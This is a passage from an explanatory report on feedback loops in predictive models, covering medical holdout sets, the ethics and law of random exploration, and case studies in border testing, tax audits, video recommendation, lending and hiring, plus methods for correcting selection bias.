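The best holdout set has 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), about 2.6% of all the women, and the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over five years is 8,172. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the learning curve, gives a best size of 13,313. This is 30% larger, but the expected number of cases is 8,164, only eight fewer.

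The harm to the held-out women is easy to overlook in a total of 8,172. The paper's two estimates of the risk without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%, imply about 17 to 32 additional cases among the 10,271 held-out women. Most of the women who benefit are different people, because the held-out women are pregnant near the end of one five-year period and the new model helps women in the next.

The numbers illustrate the method and are not a recommendation for a real health service. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not have the original ASPRE data, so they estimated the learning curve from synthetic data designed to resemble them, and they took the accuracy of the existing guidelines from a graph in another study. The published formula also seems to exaggerate the benefit of aspirin. It multiplies treated women's risk by 0.37, but the trial it relies on found that aspirin multiplies risk by 0.63. If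 the calculation used the formula as printed, the total of 8,172 is several hundred cases too low, and the best size could also change.

### Giving a loan and withholding a warning

A bank that explores by approving some applicants at random gives them the credit they asked for and bears the expected loss itself. Patients in a medical holdout set go without help they would otherwise have received, so random approval seems easier to defend.

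But a loan can harm the person who gets it. If a bank lends to 200 randomly chosen people from a group with a true repayment rate of 60%, about 120 will repay and 80 will default. With a gain of 0.2 units per repaid loan and a loss of 0.8 per default, the bank loses about 40 units. The 80 defaulters may face debt collection and have trouble borrowing again. They agreed to the loan, but they probably didn't know that the bank expected so many people like them to default.

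A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore set k too low and make too many random loans. If including the harm to borrowers quadruples the true cost, the best number of random loans halves. The small first loans and lower cut-off that Yang and colleagues propose would limit both the harm to borrowers and the bank's losses.

### The argument that not holding out is worse

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a medical holdout set "appears ethically tenuous", but argue that refusing to use one can be worse. A holdout set confines most of the harm to a small group, whereas a biased or outdated model gives poor predictions to the whole population. In the first example, 10,000 patients going without a score causes 200 bad outcomes. If the hospital instead scored everyone with a model that was no better than ordinary care, the 100,000 patients would have 2,000 bad outcomes.

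If it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, then k is infinite, the best holdout set is empty, and the hospital must accept a worse model. Going without a score matters much less for conditions such as tooth decay, which are not life-threatening and which doctors can usually identify without one.

The argument compares totals, but in medical ethics, doctors also have duties to each patient. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine this conflict in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. A doctor with access to an accurate score has a duty to use it for the patient in front of them, but if every doctor does so, the next model may be worse for all patients. Chislett and colleagues argue that keeping the old model, updating it naively and updating it with a holdout set each violate at least one ethical principle.

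Chislett and colleagues compare two real models, SPARRA and the Epic Sepsis Model. SPARRA predicts the risk that a patient in Scotland will have an emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners can see the scores but also base their decisions on many other things, and any harm from a missing score is likely to be small and slow. Chislett and colleagues think a holdout set of patients without scores could be justifiable here. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its predictions for hospital patients every 15 minutes, and a warning can prompt treatment that saves a life. They consider withholding its warnings a gross violation of research ethics, even if patients consent.

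This rules out the simplest solution to the sepsis feedback loop. More generally, as Chislett and colleagues acknowledge, patients who stand to lose more without a score can also be harmed more by an inaccurate one. A holdout set is therefore often hardest to justify for the models that most need unbiased data.

### Consent and equal treatment

Doctors usually justify a randomised trial by equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that a holdout set for an established model lacks this justification. If the model helps patients, those in the holdout set are worse off, and if it doesn't, the hospital has no reason to use it. Random allocation is easiest to defend when a hospital first introduces a model, because equipoise may exist then. Researchers in Wales, for example, tested a model of emergency admissions with a stepped-wedge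 trial, in which sites start using the model at different, randomly chosen times. But this justification ends once the trial shows that the model works, even though drift continues.

Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers are likely to differ from other patients. A model trained on them could be inaccurate for groups who rarely volunteer.

| Who is in the holdout set | Quality of the data | Main ethical difficulty |
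|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all patients | Representative | Patients don't consent, and similar patients get different care |
| All patients at randomly chosen hospitals or in randomly chosen areas | Representative only if those places are typical | Care depends on where a patient lives |
| Volunteers | Probably unrepresentative | Other patients may get a worse model, and some volunteers may feel pressure to join |

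In the UK, a hospital doesn't necessarily need consent to train a model on patients' records or to use the model in their care. Chislett and colleagues point out that withholding a patient's score is different, because it benefits the population but may not benefit the patient. They still conclude that a holdout set without consent can be acceptable if the outcome poses no immediate serious danger and the patients are not especially vulnerable.

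A random draw is fair in that it gives every group the same chance of being held out, so on average no group makes up more than its share of the held-out cases. The harm is still unequal, because a high-risk patient loses more by going without a score than a low-risk patient does.

Keeping the holdout set secret creates another problem, because a patient who knew that the hospital could calculate a score would expect the doctor to use it. Chislett and colleagues warn that putting patients in a holdout set without their consent could damage trust in the health system, and they call for patients and clinicians to help design the set.

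Survey experiments suggest that the public may object to randomisation. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, report 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often judged a randomised comparison of two policies inappropriate even when they found it acceptable to give either policy to everyone without a test. They did so even when they had no reason to prefer one policy to the other. The public might object even more strongly to a holdout set for a model that works, because the organisation knowingly leaves one group worse off. These attitudes don't settle whether randomisation is right, but an organisation that ignores them may lose the cooperation it needs.

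### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops directly. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to address any loops that remain. The article doesn't prescribe a method, so it neither requires nor forbids a holdout set. It is unclear whether "continue to learn" includes a model that staff refit by hand once a year, although such a model can have the same feedback loop.

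Article 15(4) does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set two starting dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Article 15(4) applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

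Systems already in use when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Under the EU's AI Act, a system that follows official European standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems as ready, and it concerns quality management. Developers therefore have little official guidance on handling feedback loops.

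A lender will also have to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it to evaluate creditworthiness, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, explains. If the lender plans to make some loans at random, this assessment would be a natural place to consider the harm to borrowers who default.

A further difficulty in medicine is that regulators traditionally approve a fixed product, as *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* points out. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the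 intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. A manufacturer could specify a holdout set as the source of new training data, though hospitals would have to agree to withhold those patients' scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worried that an earlier FDA proposal to allow updates without fresh approval could let the bias from naive updating go unnoticed. A plan would still have this weakness if it tested each new model only on patients whose doctors saw the old scores.

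US lending law treats random approval and random refusal differently. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age, which a lottery can ignore. But the Act also entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, so a bank that refused creditworthy people at random would presumably have to tell them they were refused by lottery. Random approval avoids this problem but can conflict with other rules. For most home mortgages, the lender must make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that the borrower can repay, so it can't use a lottery to approve people who fail that test.

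## What have systems that explore in practice shown?

The losses from exploration come immediately, while the benefits come later and are harder to count. Researchers have measured both in border testing, tax collection, online video, lending and hiring. The evidence comes from live randomised experiments and calculations on old records.

### Scarce tests at the Greek border

When Greece reopened to tourists in summer 2020, it could test fewer than one in five arrivals for COVID-19. From 6 August to 1 November, it used a system named Eva to choose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. Its designers, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describe the results in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2021).

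If Greece had tested only people from the countries with the highest recent rates, selective labels would soon have left it with no recent results from anywhere else, and it could have missed a sudden outbreak.

Each household filled in a form at least a day before arrival, and Eva used it to sort travellers into types. A type was usually a country of origin. Once a week, a regression identified regions whose travellers tested positive more often than others from the same country, and Eva made each of these regions a separate type. Test results go out of date quickly in an epidemic, so Eva used only those from the latest 14 days.

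Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so a single positive could make a country with few travellers look dangerous. Eva therefore combined each type's results with the average for similar types, a method called empirical Bayes. Suppose the average rate is 0.2% and carries as much weight as 300 tests. A country with 1 positive in 100 tests then gets an estimate of (0.6 + 1)/400, or 0.4%, instead of 1%. A country with 30 positives in 3,000 tests gets 0.93%, close to its observed rate of 1%.

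To decide which types to test, Eva gave each one an index that rises with both the estimated infection rate and the uncertainty about it. If θ is the type's unknown rate and γ is the weight given to the future, the index λ solves

λ = (1 − γ) · E[θ] + γ · E[max(θ, λ)].

A type's index is the known infection rate that would make testing another type equally worthwhile. For example, suppose a type's rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%, and γ is 0.9. The average is 0.5%, but the index is 0.83% because Greece can move the tests elsewhere if the rate proves to be low. This type therefore gets tests before one with a known rate of 0.7%.

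Laboratories took up to two days to return results, and Eva had to plan each day's 5,000 or so tests in advance. If the index had changed only when results came back, Eva would have kept sending tests to the same uncertain type. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how Eva avoided this. Whenever Eva allocated a test, it immediately added the expected result to its data. For a type with an estimated rate of 0.4%, each planned test counted as 0.004 of a positive and 0.996 of a negative. The estimate stayed the same but became less uncertain, so the index fell and later tests went to other types. A bank uses the same principle when it counts unresolved loans in its margin of error.

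The designers checked the effect of the correction on data from 1 September 2020. Without it, Eva would have tested more than half of the travellers from a country with about 0.5 infections per 1,000, but only about 30% of those from a country with 2.9 per 1,000. With it, Eva tested nearly everyone from the country with the higher rate and very few people from the other.

Eva also increased the uncertainty in its estimate for every type at the start of each day, because infection rates could have changed. The designers tuned this increase so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight. They chose 500 as roughly the number needed to tell a rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. On average, 500 tests find 2.5 infections at the higher rate and 0.5 at the lower one, so the distinction is still rough.

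### What Eva found, and what exploring cost

In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers as the same number of random tests would have. In October the ratio fell to 1.36. Fewer people were arriving, so Greece could test about 31% of them instead of 18%, and choosing whom to test mattered less. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) gives the same peak-season figure for the published version.

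Other European countries based their border rules on each country's published statistics. Eva found 1.45 times as many infections as a method that allocated tests in proportion to reported cases per head, 1.37 times as many as one that used deaths, and 1.25 times as many as one that used the share of positive tests. In October, its advantage over these methods was only 9 to 14%. Models that used the published statistics to identify countries with more than 0.5% of travellers infected did hardly better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.52.

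Greece never ran random testing alongside Eva, so these ratios are off-policy estimates, made by reweighting Eva's own results. They have a sound basis, because Eva picked travellers at random within each type, and border staff tested only 0.6% of arrivals on their own initiative. If Eva tested 60% of the travellers from a country and random testing would have reached 20%, each infection Eva found there counts as a third of an infection in the estimate for random testing. The result is still uncertain. Bastani and colleagues estimate that random testing in the peak season would have yielded 54% as many infections as Eva, plus or minus 9 percentage points.

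The comparisons also measure the benefit of targeting as a whole, and exploration was only one part of it. After mid-August, about 40% of Eva's tests went to travellers whom a greedy rule would not have tested. The travellers Eva tested had an average estimated infection rate about 20% below that of the greedy rule's choices, which indicates how much exploring reduced immediate detections. The benefit of exploring is harder to isolate because the greedy rule in this calculation uses estimates based on Eva's exploratory tests. A system that had been greedy from the start would have had worse estimates.

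Greece's own decisions also changed the data. It required travellers from ten countries to show a negative test before arrival, which lowered the infection rate among those who came. Earlier results from those countries therefore no longer applied, a problem called policy-induced drift. When Greece added several countries to the list on one day in mid-August, Eva temporarily explored more to learn the new rates. The designers estimate that acting early on Eva's warnings kept out additional infected travellers, equal in number to 6.7% of those Eva caught.

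Some officials at first considered the exploratory tests wasteful. The designers showed them a chart with the range of plausible infection rates for each type, which made clear that a type with a moderate estimate might still have a high infection rate.

### Random audits and the tax gap

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explores through a separate programme, the National Research Program, which selects about 15,000 tax returns a year at random within groups of taxpayers. Examiners check these returns almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap (the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay) and to train the model that scores returns for ordinary audits. As Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, the IRS does not use the results of ordinary audits for either purpose.

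The programme therefore works like a holdout set. But by 2022 the number of random audits had been falling for several years, and the IRS was under pressure to reduce it further. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and make no use of what the IRS already knows about where people under-report.

Henderson and colleagues worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure the tax gap. They treated the returns randomly audited from 2006 to 2014 as if they were the whole population. Each year, a simulated agency chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, received the results a year late and estimated the average under-reporting among all taxpayers. In the first two years, it chose all 600 at random.

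A method called adaptive bin sampling groups tax returns by predicted under-reporting and draws more audits from the riskier groups. Each return has a known chance of selection, so inverse-propensity weights give an unbiased estimate for the whole population.

| Method | Under-reported tax found | Bias of the population estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
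| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Upper confidence bound | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, first setting | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| ε-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, second setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Spread is the standard deviation over 20 repetitions. The confidence intervals for revenue overlap for every method except random selection, so exploration had no clear effect on revenue, but it did improve the agency's estimate of under-reporting. The greedy agency's estimate was biased by 16% on average. An error of that size in the tax gap, which the IRS put at $441 billion at the time, would be about $72 billion. The ε-greedy agency chose about a tenth of its audits at random, which cut the bias to 6%.

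An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate in any one year. When bias and spread are combined, the typical error is about 25% for the second setting of adaptive bin sampling, 19% for the greedy method and 10% for ε-greedy. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider the biased methods unacceptable for many public uses. Random errors tend to cancel out over the years, but a consistent bias does not, and federal guidance has called for statistically valid estimates.

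The greedy method raised good revenue, which fits the earlier evidence that varied cases can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Taxpayers differ widely, the mix of returns changes from year to year, and errors in the model led the agency to audit many returns that a random draw might also have picked. The agency also started with two years of random audits. Henderson and colleagues warn that greedy selection might explore too little in a larger population.

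The upper confidence bound method audited more high earners than the greedy method did, without finding more tax. It favours people whose predictions are uncertain, and predictions for high earners were uncertain because under-reporting varies greatly among them. More data would not reduce uncertainty caused by these real differences, but the algorithm could not distinguish it from uncertainty caused by a lack of data.

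These results come from a simulation on past audits, so they can't show how taxpayers would respond if the IRS changed its selection rule. Henderson and colleagues said the agency was incorporating findings from this and related research into its methods.

### Recommendations and undiscovered videos

A recommender system learns mainly about the items it shows. Chaney and colleagues simulated the consequences in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). At each step, a model shows every user the items it predicts they will value most, mixed with some randomly placed new items. The user picks one, influenced by its position in the list and an imperfect estimate of its value. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a software tool for such simulations, repeats the set-up with a model trained only once and with a model repeatedly retrained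 on choices that its own recommendations have influenced.

The loop made users' choices more alike than they would have been if everyone had received the recommendations that best matched their tastes, and users did not get correspondingly better items. The result depends on assumptions about how people choose, so it shows that the loop could have this effect but does not measure the size of the effect on any real platform.

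Companies have used bandits to counter feedback loops for years. In 2010, for example, researchers at Yahoo published a contextual bandit that chose news articles for individual readers. But the benefit is hard to measure. Ordinary A/B tests of exploration often find no effect on user engagement or a negative one, because users immediately see items the model is less certain about, while the platform benefits later from the good ones it discovers.

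Su, Wang and colleagues at Google ran live experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users. Their paper, *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), identifies a further problem. If half of the users get an exploring system and it discovers a good video, the other half can see that video too, so comparing the two groups misses the benefit. This is another case of the interference that affects A/B tests when groups share data.

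They solved this by dividing the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only a random 5% of the videos, while another 5% see only a different 5%. All of a creator's videos go to the same group. The share of users must match the share of videos, because 5% of users exploring the whole collection would hardly change it.

One group got the usual system. In the other, the platform reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it lost access to the reserved places and competed normally. The researchers then counted how many videos went on to succeed without them.

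| Positive reactions after the help ended | Period | Change in the number of such videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +59% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +54% |

Exploration therefore found videos that became very popular, as well as many that had modest success. The gap between the groups also widened over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the exploring group going on to make more videos that found an audience.

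A second experiment tested whether users benefit from a larger collection. For four weeks, the platform hid a random part of its videos from each user in one group. A model of survey answers was used to predict how many people had a satisfying visit each day. That number fell in this group, and the loss grew over time. The loss also increased roughly linearly with the number of videos hidden.

Su and colleagues conclude that exploration increases long-term satisfaction by enlarging the collection. They reach this conclusion by combining two separate experiments, but the second removed videos instead of adding them. Users might miss lost videos more than they would value the same number of new ones. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit may level off once the collection is large enough.

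A third experiment tested a form of Thompson sampling on users for six weeks, with 0.3% of traffic in each group. The ordinary system ranked videos by the predicted chance that the user would watch to the end. The exploring system replaced each prediction with a random draw around it. Positive reactions to new videos rose by 1.2 to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of topics that a user reacted to positively rose by 1.25%. The number of satisfied daily users also rose.

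This shows that exploration doesn't have to reduce satisfaction, even in the short term. The cause is less clear. Both groups shared one collection of videos, so a larger collection can't explain the difference. Su and colleagues suggest that users discovered new interests and that people on this platform prefer newer videos. If the preference for newer videos explains the gain, a greedy system that gave more weight to newness might achieve the same result.

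### Loans for rejected applicants in South Africa

A South African lender ran an experiment much like the bank example. It made small loans to low-income workers and rejected half of its new applicants. Its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes how the lender reconsidered some of the rejections at random.

About 3,000 new applicants came to eight branches between September and November 2004. Loan officers approved 1,405 of them and sorted the rest into 705 clear rejections and 787 marginal ones. A computer then randomly selected marginal applicants for the officers to approve, with a 50% chance for those with better credit scores and 25% for those with worse ones. It selected 325 and left 462 rejected.

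Officers followed the instruction to approve in only 53% of cases, partly because their pay depended on how well their loans performed. Final approvals were therefore not random, so Karlan and Zinman compared all 325 applicants the computer had randomly selected with all 462 others, which is still a fair comparison. About half of the selected applicants got a loan, so the effect on those who borrowed was roughly twice the average difference between the groups.

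The standard loan lasted four months at an annual rate of 200%, and the median amount was $127. A survey firm that did not know about the experiment interviewed 626 of the 787 households 6 to 12 months later. Selected applicants were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have experienced hunger, contrary to the harm that critics of such lending expect. Measures of depression and stress got worse, although J-PAL, a poverty research centre, reports in its summary of the research that men had fewer symptoms of depression despite more stress. After 15 to 27 months, selected applicants were more likely to have a credit score, and their scores were no worse, which suggests that the loans had not trapped them in debt.

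The marginal loans also appeared to make money for the lender, though substantially less than its ordinary loans did. The profit depends on assumptions about the cost of making an extra loan. High interest helped, because a borrower who took 1,000 rand repaid 1,470. If defaulters paid nothing and lending had no other costs, the lender would break even at a repayment rate of 68%. A bank that charges less interest would lose more on each round of exploration.

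The profit figure also covers only the applicants whom officers agreed to approve. The officers presumably chose those they considered safest, so the lender might have earned less by approving every selected applicant. The 705 clear rejections had no chance of a loan, so the experiment provides no evidence about them. The lender could not act on the results because a larger bank took it over in 2005. The experiment therefore provides evidence of mistaken refusals, but not of what happens when a lender retrains its model on the outcomes.

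### Interviews for overlooked applicants

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their applications alone, and about 90% of the interviews did not lead to a hire.

The researchers trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017 and applied them to those from 2018 and early 2019. One selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, and the other used an upper confidence bound. Both updated as outcomes arrived.

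| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Greedy algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm selected almost six times as large a share of Black and Hispanic applicants as the greedy one, because these groups were rare in the training data and predictions about them were therefore less certain. Versions of the algorithms that were not given applicants' race, ethnicity or gender also selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

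All these results are retrospective, because the company never used either algorithm. Li and colleagues say that an ideal test would have randomised the method of selection. They knew the race and gender of every applicant, so they could work out the demographic mix of the people each algorithm would choose. But they knew the outcome only for people whom recruiters had interviewed, and had to estimate it for everyone else.

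The estimates in the table use propensity weights, which are valid only if recruiters did not rely on information missing from the data. This assumption is more plausible here than in lending, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw largely the same information as the algorithms.

The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others, which allowed a second check. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better at interview, although they should have done better if recruiters were good at spotting strengths that weren't in the recorded data. Among applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from the exploring algorithm were more likely to be hired.

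The records also limited how much the exploring algorithm could learn. When it selected someone recruiters had rejected, there was no outcome to add to its data. A live system would have interviewed that person and learned from the result, so the study can't show how much exploration would have improved later decisions. In an extension, Li and colleagues artificially changed applicants' quality over time and found that exploring algorithms learned about the changes more effectively.

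Being hired is also an imperfect measure of quality, since it depends on the company's own interviewers and on whether the applicant accepts. If interviewers are biased, the algorithm learns their bias. Among the few employees with later records, both algorithms' scores were more closely related to performance ratings and promotions than the recruiters' preferences were, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

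### Where exploration paid, and how soon

| Decision | Time until a result | Where exploration paid | Small or unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border tests | Up to 2 days | More infections found than by random testing, within one season | Advantage over a greedy system |
| Tax audits | About a year | Better estimates of under-reporting, in a simulation | No clear gain in revenue |
| Video recommendations | Days to months | More successful videos within a week, and still after three months | Direct effect of a larger collection on satisfaction |
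| Loans | 4 months for repayment, 6 to 27 months for effects on borrowers | Profitable loans and higher incomes among people the lender had refused | Effect on later lending decisions |
| Job interviews | After interviews and an offer | A wider range of applicants, in a retrospective study | Fewer estimated hires than with a greedy algorithm |

The largest gains are measured against random selection or human judgement, which a greedy algorithm may also beat. In the two studies that estimated a greedy algorithm's results, exploration brought no immediate gain on the main measure. The exploring hiring algorithm had an estimated yield of 27%, compared with 32% for the greedy one. The tax simulation found slightly less revenue with exploration, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither study was well suited to detecting a later benefit, because the hiring algorithm had no access to the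 outcomes of the unusual applicants it chose, and the simulated tax agency already had two years of random audits.

Exploration is easier to justify when results arrive quickly. Eva could use the result of an exploratory test within two days, while the infection rate it revealed was still current. A tax office waits about a year for an audit result, and by then taxpayers and tax rules may have changed. Low stakes also help, as on a video platform, where a dull video wastes a few seconds of a viewer's time. This may be why, of these five cases, only the video platform ran an exploring system and a greedy one side by side on live decisions.

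## How far can the bias be corrected without randomising?

Some organisations can't randomise. A hospital can't ethically withhold sepsis warnings at random, and a bank that needs a better model now can't wait two years for the results of random loans. Statisticians can correct some of the bias in existing records, but each method relies on an assumption in place of randomisation.

### When outcomes are missing at random

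Many corrections assume that the missing outcomes are "missing at random". The name is misleading, because nobody has to draw lots. It means that, among applicants with the same recorded features, the decision to approve is unrelated to whether the applicant would repay. If X stands for the features, A for approval and Y for repayment, the condition is

P(A = 1 | X, Y) = P(A = 1 | X).

A bank that always follows its score meets this condition, provided it keeps every feature the score used.

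Now suppose a loan officer can override the score. The officer interviews 200 applicants with identical records, of whom 140 would repay. The officer finds 100 of them convincing, and 85 of these would repay, compared with 55 of the other 100. If the officer approves only the convincing ones and doesn't record why, the bank will see a repayment rate of 85%. A model fitted to these records will predict 85% for the refused applicants too, which is 30 percentage points too high. The refused applicants' outcomes are missing not at random, because the decision depended on something that predicts repayment but isn't in the records.

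*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives other causes. Staff may refuse applicants because of a court judgment that the model ignores, or new privacy rules may remove a feature that an earlier model used. A bank can't easily tell from its records whether it has this problem, because it would need the missing outcomes to check.

Correction also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. Lenders often meet either this condition or the missing-at-random condition, but not both. An automatic threshold satisfies the missing-at-random condition but never approves some kinds of applicant. Officers with discretion may approve a few applicants of every kind, but often for unrecorded reasons, which can violate the missing-at-random condition. Random approval satisfies both conditions.

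*Tackling Credit Fairness and Missed Business Opportunities with Reject Inference* (Mirpourian, 2024), a guide for lenders, lists both conditions as requirements for matching. Matching compares each refused applicant with approved applicants who had a similar estimated chance of approval.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have done

Reject inference means assigning likely outcomes to refused applicants and adding them to the training data. The crudest version labels them all as defaulters. Another fits a model to the approved applicants and uses the model's predictions to label the refused ones. Parcelling sorts refused applicants into bands by predicted risk and randomly labels a share of each band as defaulters. An analyst who thinks refused applicants are riskier than their records suggest can raise that share.

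If a bank labels refused applicants with its own predictions and refits the same kind of model, the new model will largely reproduce the old predictions, because the predicted labels contain no new evidence about repayment. Any improvement has to come from something else, such as a different type of model or outside knowledge about refused applicants.

The 1979 Heckman model is designed for outcomes that are missing not at random. It estimates the approval decision and the outcome together, and allows unrecorded factors to affect both. But it relies on strong assumptions about those factors, typically that they follow a bell curve.

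Kozodoi and colleagues propose a more selective method, bias-aware self-learning. It first sets aside the refused applicants least like the approved ones, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those most like the approved ones, because they add little information. A simple logistic regression then labels only the applicants with the most extreme predictions, marking more of them as defaulters than as repayers. A more flexible model trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until the flexible model's estimated performance stops improving.

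### What 1,967 random loans revealed

Kozodoi and colleagues tested these methods on small loans that the lender Monedo made in Spain. They counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell at least three months behind on payments.

| Applications | Number | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the usual process | 39,579 | 39% |
| Refused | 18,047 | Unknown |
| Approved at random | 1,967 | 66% |

Monedo had historically accepted 20 to 40% of applicants. If the three groups came from similar applicants, these figures imply that 73 to 84% of refused applicants would have become bad borrowers, so most refusals were correct. (The file must include only some of the refusals, since it contains more accepted applications than refused ones.)

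The researchers first tested ways to estimate how well a model would perform among all applicants. Calculating the AUC from accepted loans alone gave a typical error of 0.123. Giving more weight to accepted applicants who resembled the whole population did not help, and the error was 0.128. Their own method, Bayesian evaluation, reduced the error to 0.011. It assigns each refused applicant a random outcome, using an earlier score as the chance of default, and calculates the AUC for accepted and refused applicants together. It then repeats this with new random outcomes and averages the results.

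Such errors matter when a lender chooses between models. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) ranked versions of a model by their AUC on accepted loans and again by their AUC on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.013, so choosing the version with the best results on accepted loans would have been little better than choosing at random.

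Correcting the training data brought smaller gains. The table shows results on the random loans, with the share of bad loans averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40%.

| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among those the model would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman model (best version) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
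| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Only four of the nine corrections tested had a better average rank than ignoring refused applicants. The best method would avoid about 18 bad loans in every 1,000. Labelling all refused applicants as bad gave the worst results, even though most of them probably were bad.

Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training would raise profit by up to 2.07 cents per dollar lent, and that using better evaluation to choose the acceptance rate would raise it by up to 5.67 cents. These figures depend on assumed loan sizes, interest rates and losses. The paper also reports that better evaluation would gain $29.27 on an average loan of $375, which conflicts with its maximum of 5.67 cents per dollar, or about $21 on a loan of that size.

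Without the 1,967 random loans, the researchers could not have known that Bayesian evaluation was accurate or that most training corrections achieved little. Another lender can't assume it would get the same results, because Bayesian evaluation depends on the old model's scores. If a bank's old model gives a group a 75% chance of repaying when the true rate is 85%, the method will simulate outcomes using the 75% rate and appear to confirm that the bank should refuse the group.

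Monedo's approval process was also fully automated, so the missing-at-random condition was plausible. In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues varied how many decisions staff overrode for reasons hidden from the model. The Heckman model did very badly with few overrides but became the best choice when staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions. A lender therefore needs to know how its staff made past decisions before choosing a correction.

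### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Some organisations have run an experiment without intending to, because chance decides which employee handles a case and some employees are stricter than others. Chance therefore affects who gets approved.

Suppose that two loan officers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned applicants. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 540 repay. The lenient officer approves 700, of whom 615 repay. Since the two sets of applicants are alike, the lenient officer's 100 additional loans produced about 75 additional repayments. The repayment rate among these marginal applicants is

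(615 − 540) / (700 − 600) = 75%.

The lenient officer's overall repayment rate of 88% would have hidden this. The method works even if officers rely on unrecorded impressions, because chance gives both the same mix of applicants. But it requires that the officer affects repayment only through the decision to lend, and that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would.

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a British lender that charged about 600% interest a year on small, short-term loans. Its branches assigned first-time applicants to examiners by blind rotation, but matched some foreign-born applicants with examiners of the same background. Examiners could approve or refuse a loan but couldn't change its terms, so they plausibly affected repayment only through that decision. The study covered 45,507 applications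 and 254 examiners. An applicant assigned to the most lenient examiner was 36 percentage points more likely to take out a loan than one assigned to the strictest.

Among marginal borrowers, 44.7% defaulted on their first loan, compared with 35.0% of all borrowers. But default on the first loan predicted long-term profit poorly, because that profit came largely from customers who kept borrowing. Marginal immigrant applicants brought in £570 more than marginal native-born ones, and marginal older applicants brought in £347 more than marginal younger ones, so examiners had been too strict with immigrants and older applicants. Dobbie and colleagues attribute this to bonuses that depended on early defaults and the number of loans instead of long-term profit.

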